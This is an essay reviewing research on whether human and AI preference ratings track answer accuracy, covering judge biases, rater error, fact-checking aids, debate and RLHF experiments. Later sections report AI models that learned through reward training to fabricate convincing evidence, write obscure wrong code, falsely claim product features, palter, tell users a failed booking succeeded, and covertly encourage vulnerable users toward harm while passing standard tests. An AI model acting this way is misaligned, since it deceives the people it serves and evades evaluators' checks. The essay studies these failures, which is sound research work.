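The simple model assumes that judges choose at random when two answers don't differ in correctness. If judges prefer one model's style instead, the models' ranking can change. Suppose the answers in 58% of pairs don't differ in correctness, and B wins 55% of those pairs. In the example with q = 0.7, A's win rate then falls by 2.9 percentage points, from 52% to 49.1%, and B ranks higher despite being less accurate.

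In Remeli and Hardt's data, the share of such pairs was about 58%. Their rankings held up because the judge's other preferences mostly favoured the more accurate model. When they used only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, the ranking still put only about 16% of model pairs in the wrong order.

Part of the reason was a fault that they call echo, in which some models give their final answer and then repeat it, or invent a new question and answer that too. Software that looked for echo in the BBH answers flagged none of GPT-4o's and 98% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model. Since the models that echoed more also tended to be less accurate, a judge who disliked echo would tend to favour the more accurate model, even without knowing which answers were right.

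To test whether echo changed the judge's choices, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs of answers without echo and added three repetitions of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. The judge, o3 in this case, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when A had the repetitions and rose to 81% when B had them. In the 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the repetitions had no clear effect.

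This partly supports the defenders, because o3 largely ignored a strong surface cue when correctness could decide the comparison. But the ranking also benefited because clumsy presentation happened to coincide with low accuracy. A developer could train a model to stop repeating itself without making it more accurate. The model would then win more comparisons, and repetition would no longer help identify weaker models. Developers have a reason to remove any fault that loses them votes, so such cues probably become less informative as models improve.

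### From model judges to human voters

Remeli and Hardt's judges were language models, which have biases. Arena (2026), for example, found that such models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The judges also had to say only which answer was more likely to be correct, while Arena asks people which answer best fits their needs. A person who votes for the friendlier answer has followed Arena's instructions, even if the other answer is correct.

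Some studies find that human ratings and benchmark scores correlate. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared judgements from more than 2,000 annotators with results on 160 benchmarks. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human evaluations. But the study covered only four models, all chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 at different sizes. If larger versions are better at most things, almost any two measures of quality will correlate. The exceptions are more informative. Three of the human evaluations, including those for safety and dishonesty under adversarial questioning, correlated negatively with the benchmarks.

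In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.73 between benchmark progress and human ratings across ten models. However, changes in the two were unrelated after further training on votes.

Arena's factuality audit is closer to the disputed case, because it covers ordinary visitors voting on their own questions. Across models, Arena found only a "weak positive correlation" between preference and factuality scores. Most of the models that people liked best lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. Anthropic's models generally scored higher on preference, and OpenAI's newest models on factuality.

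That is far from the close match in Remeli and Hardt's tests, but the two studies measure different things. A benchmark measures whether a model reached the right answer. Arena's factuality score reflects how likely each checkable claim in a response is to be true, so a model can score well by making few claims, while a thorough answer has more chances to include a mistake. Some of the popular models may have lost points because they gave more information. Even so, the audit is good evidence that Arena's preference scores can't be used as a measure of factual accuracy, and the company drew the same conclusion when it added a separate measure.

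### Models trained to win

The models in Remeli and Hardt's study were not trained to please the judges that ranked them. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained some of them on human preferences, so the results apply to models with ordinary preference training. But the critics worry about a developer who optimises a model for the same kind of judgement that later ranks it, and Remeli and Hardt say they did not test this.

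Such training could lower q in a model's comparisons, or give the model an advantage when both answers are right or both are wrong. Remeli and Hardt showed that judges' biases were small enough, or favourable enough, in one group of models. They needed the known answers to do so, and would need them again to check that this still held after developers had trained against the judge.

### The right order does not show how good the models are

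Even a perfectly accurate ranking shows only how models compare with each other. Adding 100 points to every Bradley–Terry score changes none of the predicted win rates, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the leading model is right 95% of the time or 30%. Remeli and Hardt warn that one cannot detect "collective incompetence" from a ranking.

Gemma 3 27B's marking of SimpleQA shows that a good ranking reveals little about absolute accuracy. The three least accurate models were wrong on at least 89% of the questions they attempted, but Gemma marked only 8% to 22% of their answers as incorrect. It marked 1% to 2% of the three most accurate models' answers as incorrect. This difference was enough to put most of the models in the right order, although Gemma missed at least three-quarters of the weakest models' errors.

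A company choosing between two chatbots may need to know only which one ranks higher, but someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know how often the model is right. Even the most accurate model in the SimpleQA test was wrong on 46% of the questions it attempted.

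## What human raters can and cannot detect

A wrong answer loses votes only if raters doubt a claim, check it, understand what they find, and give the error more weight than whatever they liked about the answer. The user who voted for the longer answer about 1,003 never doubted the claim. Dividing by 17 takes less than a minute, but nothing in the answer gave the user a reason to do it.

Limited time and knowledge both make it harder for raters to detect errors. Raters who are paid a fixed sum per comparison earn less per hour if they stop to check something, and Wen and colleagues also gave their raters a time limit. Someone new to a subject may not realise that a claim needs checking, in which case a search engine doesn't help. Raters who can't judge the content tend to judge the delivery instead. That often works with people, who usually sound less sure of things they don't know, but a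 language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

Raters may also notice an error and vote for the answer anyway because they find it better in other ways. A single vote doesn't show whether the rater missed the error or forgave it. An evaluator can find the errors that raters forgave by asking about accuracy separately, but raters who miss errors need help finding them.

### Counting the errors that raters miss

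*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which faults affect the overall score people give a text. One group of paid online workers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault. Factual errors, and errors in restating what the request said, lowered it much less.

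The workers who looked for errors may have missed many, so Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they also marked some texts themselves. They collected 1,500 new texts and used hidden instructions to make some sound confident and others cautious. The table leaves out refusals. Its last column assumes that every text the workers flagged contained a factual error, so the actual false approval rates were probably higher.

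| Style of the text | Texts with factual errors, according to workers | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers | Implied false approval rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. A bias like this can reverse a ranking, because a developer can raise a model's false approval rate just by making its answers sound more confident.

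The researchers marked only 300 texts for each kind of error. If they spread these evenly over the five styles, each style had about 60, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three texts. So the study doesn't establish that assertive texts contain more errors. The gap between the workers and the researchers is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts and typically more than £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes on a pair. They had to check both texts for seven kinds of error in that time, so few can have looked up many facts.

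Most of the workers were paying attention. When Hosking and colleagues included responses written for a different request, workers gave them the lower rating more than 97% of the time. But the workers also marked these responses as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. A good impression could hide errors in the same way, and in the second experiment ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

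### Errors that raters miss and errors that they forgive

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) knew where the errors were because they had planted them. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the quality of the English and the number of false claims, and corrected the results by hand. Some of the errors were absurd, such as advice to cope with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and doing "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

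In all, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, which Wu and Aji turned into Elo ratings:

| Type of answer | Length in words | Crowd rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | About 100 | 1,091 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | About 100 | 1,041 |
| Several major factual errors | About 100 | 1,025 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | About 100 | 1,015 |
| Correct but short | About 50 | 970 |

These ratings imply that an answer with major errors would beat a correct answer half its length 58% of the time and a correct answer of the same length 41% of the time. It leads the ungrammatical answer by only 10 rating points, which is close to a tie, so the evidence that workers minded bad grammar more than false claims is weak. The evidence that length influenced them is stronger.

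We can't tell from these ratings alone whether the workers forgave the errors or missed them, so Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. For accuracy, the workers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955. Since this score covered only accuracy, they could hardly have been excusing errors because of an answer's other qualities.

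When GPT-4 acted as the judge, its explanations sometimes identified major errors in an answer that it still preferred to a short correct one. Once it had to judge accuracy separately, it ranked the answers by how serious their errors were. Separate scores did little for the crowd raters, who had mostly missed the errors, but they helped GPT-4 because it had detected errors and given them too little weight.

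It is less clear how far these results apply to attentive users. The site made workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and their choices agreed with a more educated panel's only slightly more often than chance. A rater who accepts advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day is probably not reading closely. Careful readers also miss errors, though. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) caught only 44% of the errors planted in AI ratings of teaching videos.

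### How stable preferences are

Raters may lack the facts to recognise what they want, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, also question whether raters know what they want. They draw on sixty years of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and made one up to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant.

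Raters may do the same when they judge whether a response is harmful or politically neutral. Even "helpful" can mean informative to one person and comforting to another. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two collections of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better, so their criticism applies less when a rater has noticed a plain factual mistake.

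In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a trick from psychology to test whether raters recognise their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of each person's pairs, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected and asked them to explain their choice. In 91% of these 200 swaps, participants gave no sign in their explanations of having noticed. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

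The experiment shows that a rater's written justification is poor evidence that the label records a considered judgement. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are meaningless. The participants could no longer see both responses, and a person can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose even if they did prefer it at the time. Some of them gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

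Wu tested how much bad labels would matter by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in part of a public data set and training reward models on the result. In a small reward model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, and in a larger one it halved at 33%. Pairwise accuracy, the usual quality check, measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

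The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures behave so differently. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a share s of the labels is swapped at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.8 − 0.6s

Without swaps, the odds are 4 to 1, and the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The gap halves when the odds fall to 2 to 1, which happens at s = 22%. A keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it hardly changes while the gap shrinks.

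Random instability in raters' choices weakens a preference without reversing it, and more votes can recover much of the loss. Instability that follows a pattern does more damage. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the same number of labels on clear-cut pairs did much less harm. Raters are probably least consistent on close pairs, although Wu showed this only for model judges. Wu swapped these labels artificially, so nobody yet knows what share of real labels is unstable enough to matter.

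### What people say they value and what they reward

Raters generally say they care about facts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a data set from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated how important several qualities were in AI responses. They gave "factual and informative" an average of 89 out of 100, nearly tied with helpfulness for the highest score. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models, usually with four models answering the same prompt.

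Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had the strongest association with these ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 5.6 points higher out of 100. The same increase in relevance to the prompt, measured by software, was associated with ratings 3.7 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with ratings 1.9 points higher.

People may still have been sincere about their priorities, since those who gave a quality more importance did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But their priorities did not, on average, predict how they responded to the text features that Chen and colleagues chose to represent each quality. People seem to reward their impression of a quality, and they form that impression partly from other features. For example, longer responses seemed more "factual and informative"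 to them.

That phrase covers two things, and a longer response may well be more informative. Chen and colleagues did not check any facts, so their data can't show how often the impression was wrong. But their findings, together with the results on assertive wording, explain how someone can sincerely value accuracy and still vote for a less accurate answer. Asking raters to care more about accuracy is unlikely to fix that.

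### Giving raters evidence and practice

Defenders of human evaluation can reply that these studies tested people working quickly and alone, and that developers could give raters better conditions. The easiest improvement is a checklist. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters who had checked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. A checklist makes raters give more weight to the errors they find, but they still have to find the errors themselves.

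*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough test of assistance. Online workers who could search the web judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict on each sentence, from five or six judgements on average, was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker that also searched the web was right 87.7% of the time without human help.

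The fact-checker's confidence was low on 280 sentences, and it got only 60.5% of them right. Jain and colleagues tested whether it could still help people check these sentences. They gave different groups different parts of its output: search results, quoted passages, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score.

Only one version of the fact-checker's output clearly helped raters. It showed them the search results and quoted passages without the reasoning or verdict, and they got 73.3% right, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. This version raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was correct, and raters who saw it did no worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong.

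Adding the reasoning and the verdict had a larger effect in both directions. Raters got up to 86% right when the fact-checker was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy did not reliably improve. In effect, the fact-checker's explanation persuaded them whether or not it was true, which is the same problem with chatbot answers that the fact-checker was supposed to solve.

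Practice may have helped more than any of these tools. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, although some of the increase could reflect weaker raters dropping out. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference to these more practised raters' accuracy, and the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it. Evaluators would therefore have to keep testing whether a form of help still works.

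The best result, 91.3% correct, came from letting the fact-checker decide the sentences where its confidence was high and a majority of raters with quoted evidence decide the other 280. The raters improved on the fact-checker's accuracy while judging only about 15% of the sentences. Written critiques have had less success, based on one example. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in other models' work, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

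### Letting models argue

Evidence is of little use to a rater who sees no reason to doubt an answer. In a debate, a second model gives the rater a reason by arguing for the opposite answer. After several rounds of argument between the two models, the rater decides between the answers. Advocates of debate hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debates between AI models help people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptical, took part in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so it was often wrong. Judges could question the models, and a session took about 11 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and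 went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

The sessions with a single model as adviser give an unusually direct measure of how well people resist a false argument. When judges started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, 51% gave it up.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of biological molecules). They arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

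The 16-point gain from debate is less impressive than it sounds, because the judges started below the 50% they would have gotten by guessing and ended only a little above it. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the final 9-point difference between debate and a single adviser could easily be chance. Combining several judges' votes after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised final accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the debate among themselves did not make judges more accurate.

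The table shows the main results. The rows for Jain's group compare different rounds or groups of raters, while the debate and adviser rows compare judgements before and after the debate or advice.

| Form of help | Study | Without help or before | With help or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence, hard sentences | Jain and colleagues | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Practice, all sentences | Jain and colleagues | 75.1% | 82.7% |
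| Single adviser, COVID-19 claims | Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, COVID-19 claims | Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, unfamiliar science | Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, unfamiliar science | Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate and weighted voting, unfamiliar science | Carro and colleagues | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate doesn't always help raters. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two opposing arguments about each sentence, but the raters' accuracy did not improve, possibly because neither side offered a rebuttal. Carro and colleagues report that earlier debate experiments had mixed results, with better results when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see.

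Quoted evidence saves raters time finding sources, practice makes them better at checking, and debate can draw their attention to a claim they would otherwise have accepted. None of these gives raters the knowledge to follow a difficult argument. Debate also helps only when one side is right, as was the case in both studies, where exactly one of the two positions was true. Two chatbots can easily both be wrong, and the judge can then only choose between their errors.

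Voters in ordinary preference comparisons get very little of this help. An Arena visitor sees two answers, but neither model has read the other's answer or pointed out its mistakes, as the models would in a debate.

A developer could build debate into evaluation and training, but the human studies used models not trained to win these debates. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained by debating before a weaker model that acted as judge. Accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

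## Experiments on whether approval training makes wrong answers more convincing

Critics point out that raters miss many errors, and they also claim that training on approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. To test the second claim, researchers need the same model before and after training, questions with known answers, and people who judge the model's answers without knowing which are right. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, and in December 2025 three other researchers published a serious criticism of it.

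### A reading test and a programming test

Wen and colleagues used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Meta's Llama-2-7B answered questions from QuALITY, a collection of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, which has an average of about 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

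Wen and colleagues first trained both models to imitate sample solutions and then applied RLHF, using three rewards in place of human approval. For reading, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and another from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts.

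Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question and could look at the passage. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues gave the raters practice, dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model, and paid more for correct verdicts. The raters did not know which version of the model they were judging.

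Most people who vote on chatbot answers work under worse conditions than these raters did. But a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so the raters could check only parts of it.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. Raters approved more of their answers anyway:

| Reward used in training | Change in total approval | False approval rate, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
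|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on QuALITY arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they can't have risen just because training corrected the obvious errors. Each rate is based on only about 100 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points. In the first row, raters ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

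Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading set-ups and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible raters did not cause the result. The raters did not try less hard either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540).

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

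Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's inventions more believable. One rater said they agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The trained model also picked out real quotations that seemed to support its choice. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their faulty causal reasoning was harder to spot.

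The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated loops. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

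Wen and colleagues tested whether the reward caused the rise in false approvals by training the models on true correctness instead. They had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each set. Accuracy rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had under the stand-in rewards. On reading questions, raters often said they were unsure, because this training had not improved the explanations. So reinforcement learning does not by itself produce convincing errors, and flaws in the reward probably caused most of the effect.

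They also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. So a developer can't assume that a detector built to catch deliberate deception will find errors that training made convincing by accident.

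### Stories that the models never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll initially set out to extend this work. They reran the automatic part of the reading experiment with the Arena-trained reward model, and again the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen's group had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which the group had not known.

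The training code kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, although Llama-2-7B can process 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 88% as insufficient. The model being trained had to guess most of its answers and could improve only its arguments for them.

The two reward models for the reading task were given none of the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the options and the argument itself. A reward model with those inputs can learn which arguments sound right, but it can't check them against the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the main text does not discuss the story's omission, and the paper never mentions the shortened stories.

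The programming experiment has a milder form of the problem. The experiment's code cut off the task description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

The researchers then repeated the Arena-vote reading experiment, giving both the model and the reward model the full stories. This required a newer model that could read longer texts, Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and marked for the reward model which quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%.

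### What the rerun leaves open

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups without human raters. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, so they could run only a few. Their result shows that RLHF can make a model much more accurate on this task when the reward model has the evidence. It does not show what happened to the false approval rate. The new model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and people might have found those wrong answers either more or less convincing than before.

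In a check that also complicates the explanation, they put back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full stories had helped. Yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Either the newer model or the new prompts had already removed it, and they did not find out which. They conclude that the original finding is fragile because it disappeared after changes that any developer might make.

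That conclusion is reasonable for the fall in accuracy but less secure for the claim about raters, because Wen and colleagues' result did not depend on such a fall. They found that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to argue better, and only people's judgments could show whether this one was.

Wen's group answered in a reply published with the criticism. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a model deliberately built with a flaw so that researchers can study it, and say the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They did not prompt the models to deceive anyone, give them deceptive examples or reward deception directly, so they still regard the effect on people as unintended. They also defend the set-up as realistic, because popular training software cuts off long texts and many companies can't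 afford to train on them. They argue that a reward model without access to the story imitates a human rater who has too little time to check a long article.

Their last point is somewhat persuasive, because people do approve summaries of documents they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would learn to score plausibility. But the people whose QuALITY verdicts Wen's group used had more help than the reward model, such as opposing arguments or a tool that confirmed quotations. The shortened stories are harder to defend, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let the model read the full text. The original paper also presented its results as coming from "a standard RLHF pipeline", and most readers would not have expected a standard pipeline to have missing stories.

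The human results still hold for those particular models. Raters who had the passage in front of them approved wrong answers much more often after the models were trained, and nobody has shown an error in that measurement. The tricks worked even though these raters had more information than the reward model. So the reading experiments support the claim that RLHF can produce errors that fool people too if the reward cannot distinguish right from wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in commercial training. The programming result is stronger, although it depends on a reward based on only two easy tests.

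### Which features training makes more common

A theoretical result helps to explain why the stories made such a difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, asked when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The direction depends on a covariance between agreement and reward among the answers that the original model would give. When training moves the model only a little, this reduces to a comparison of two averages. With the penalty β described earlier, the change is roughly

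change in frequency ≈ (1/β) × q × (1 − q) × (average reward with agreement − average reward without it)

where q is how often the original model agrees. Suppose it agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, these answers score 0.2 higher on average, and β is 0.5. The formula gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.08, so agreement rises from 30% to roughly 38%. If the agreeing answers scored lower on average, training would make agreement rarer.

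The same arithmetic applies to any feature of an answer, including whether it is right. A reward model without access to the story gives right and wrong answers about the same average score, unless they sound different. Training then has little effect on accuracy, but it makes quotations and consistent arguments more common if those raise the score. When the reward model can check answers against the story, right answers score higher and accuracy should rise, as it did in the rerun.

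The formula also shows that a small average advantage for an error is enough, even if raters don't favour it every time, and that stronger optimisation (a lower β) enlarges the effect. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from becoming more common, while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would produce. This requires the developer to recognise the unwanted feature. Software can often detect agreement with the user, but recognising a convincing wrong answer requires knowing the right one.

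### When the model has the facts

The reading model mostly lacked the information to answer correctly. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that had the information they needed. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices of three products. The assistant can also see a table of their features. In the table, the cheapest product is listed as having the feature, lacking it, or unspecified.

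The title uses "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who applied the word to speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Liang and colleagues counted how often an assistant based on Llama-3-8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature:

| What the table said about the feature | Assistant said the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
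| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To see whether training had confused the assistant about the facts, they also asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had mostly kept its knowledge of the products but become less committed to reporting it.

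Satisfaction rose at the same time, and more than 80% of the trained assistant's responses received the highest score. The assistant also more often made statements that were literally true but misleading, which philosophers call paltering. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its risks. Paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points in the shopping test, and its estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. Paltering is especially hard for evaluators to detect because a fact-checker who checks each sentence may find nothing false.

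Liang and colleagues had trained the assistants for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), using feedback from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people. The larger model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations before finding out whether the product met the customer's needs. A more suspicious customer would have rewarded false claims less, so the size of the effect depends on how gullible the simulated customer was. The effects were also much smaller in 2,400 advice scenarios outside the shop, where the four measured kinds of misleading language rose by 8 to 10 points. A model labelled the responses, and human raters often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading.

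Even so, the experiment answers one objection to the reading study. The assistant could have satisfied many customers honestly and could detect when an honest answer wouldn't satisfy them, yet it learned to make false claims. The customer's ignorance was also realistic, because shoppers usually ask about features they can't check themselves.

### Feedback from annotators and from users

Chandna and colleagues limit their doubts to training on paid annotators' judgements. They accept that optimising for users' feedback can teach models to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial products, as with OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. Carroll had helped lead an early experiment on this.

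Feedback from paid annotators and feedback from users create different incentives. A paid annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's question, follows written instructions and may lose the job for careless work. Users judge answers about their own lives, without instructions, and sometimes hope for a particular reply. Their feedback costs the developer nothing, and satisfied users are good for business. Arena voters ask the questions themselves, as users do, but usually leave after one exchange.

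In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Before this training, the model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model reported the error. After training, the model often said the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

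Another scenario involved people who wanted a chatbot's support for drug use, violence or theft. Williams and colleagues had only some of these users give good feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when the users who did so were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect this.

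An average preference score would hardly show it either. Suppose a model wins every comparison judged by 2% of voters and half of those judged by everyone else. Its overall win rate is 51%, enough to separate first from second place on Arena in November 2026, and nobody could tell from the ranking that the lead came from a small group of vulnerable people.

Attempts to fix the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely changed the behaviour. Using a model judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

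Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would. It shows that a model becomes good at finding such users through training, if they exist. The model was also small and its training method simple by 2026 standards, and the results are best read as an early warning.

### Training that aims at persuasion

Unlike the experiments described so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were meant to change people's minds, and measured what happened to the models' accuracy. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models, each instructed to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model with web search then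 checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

They trained one version of Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. For the other version, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

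| Training method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

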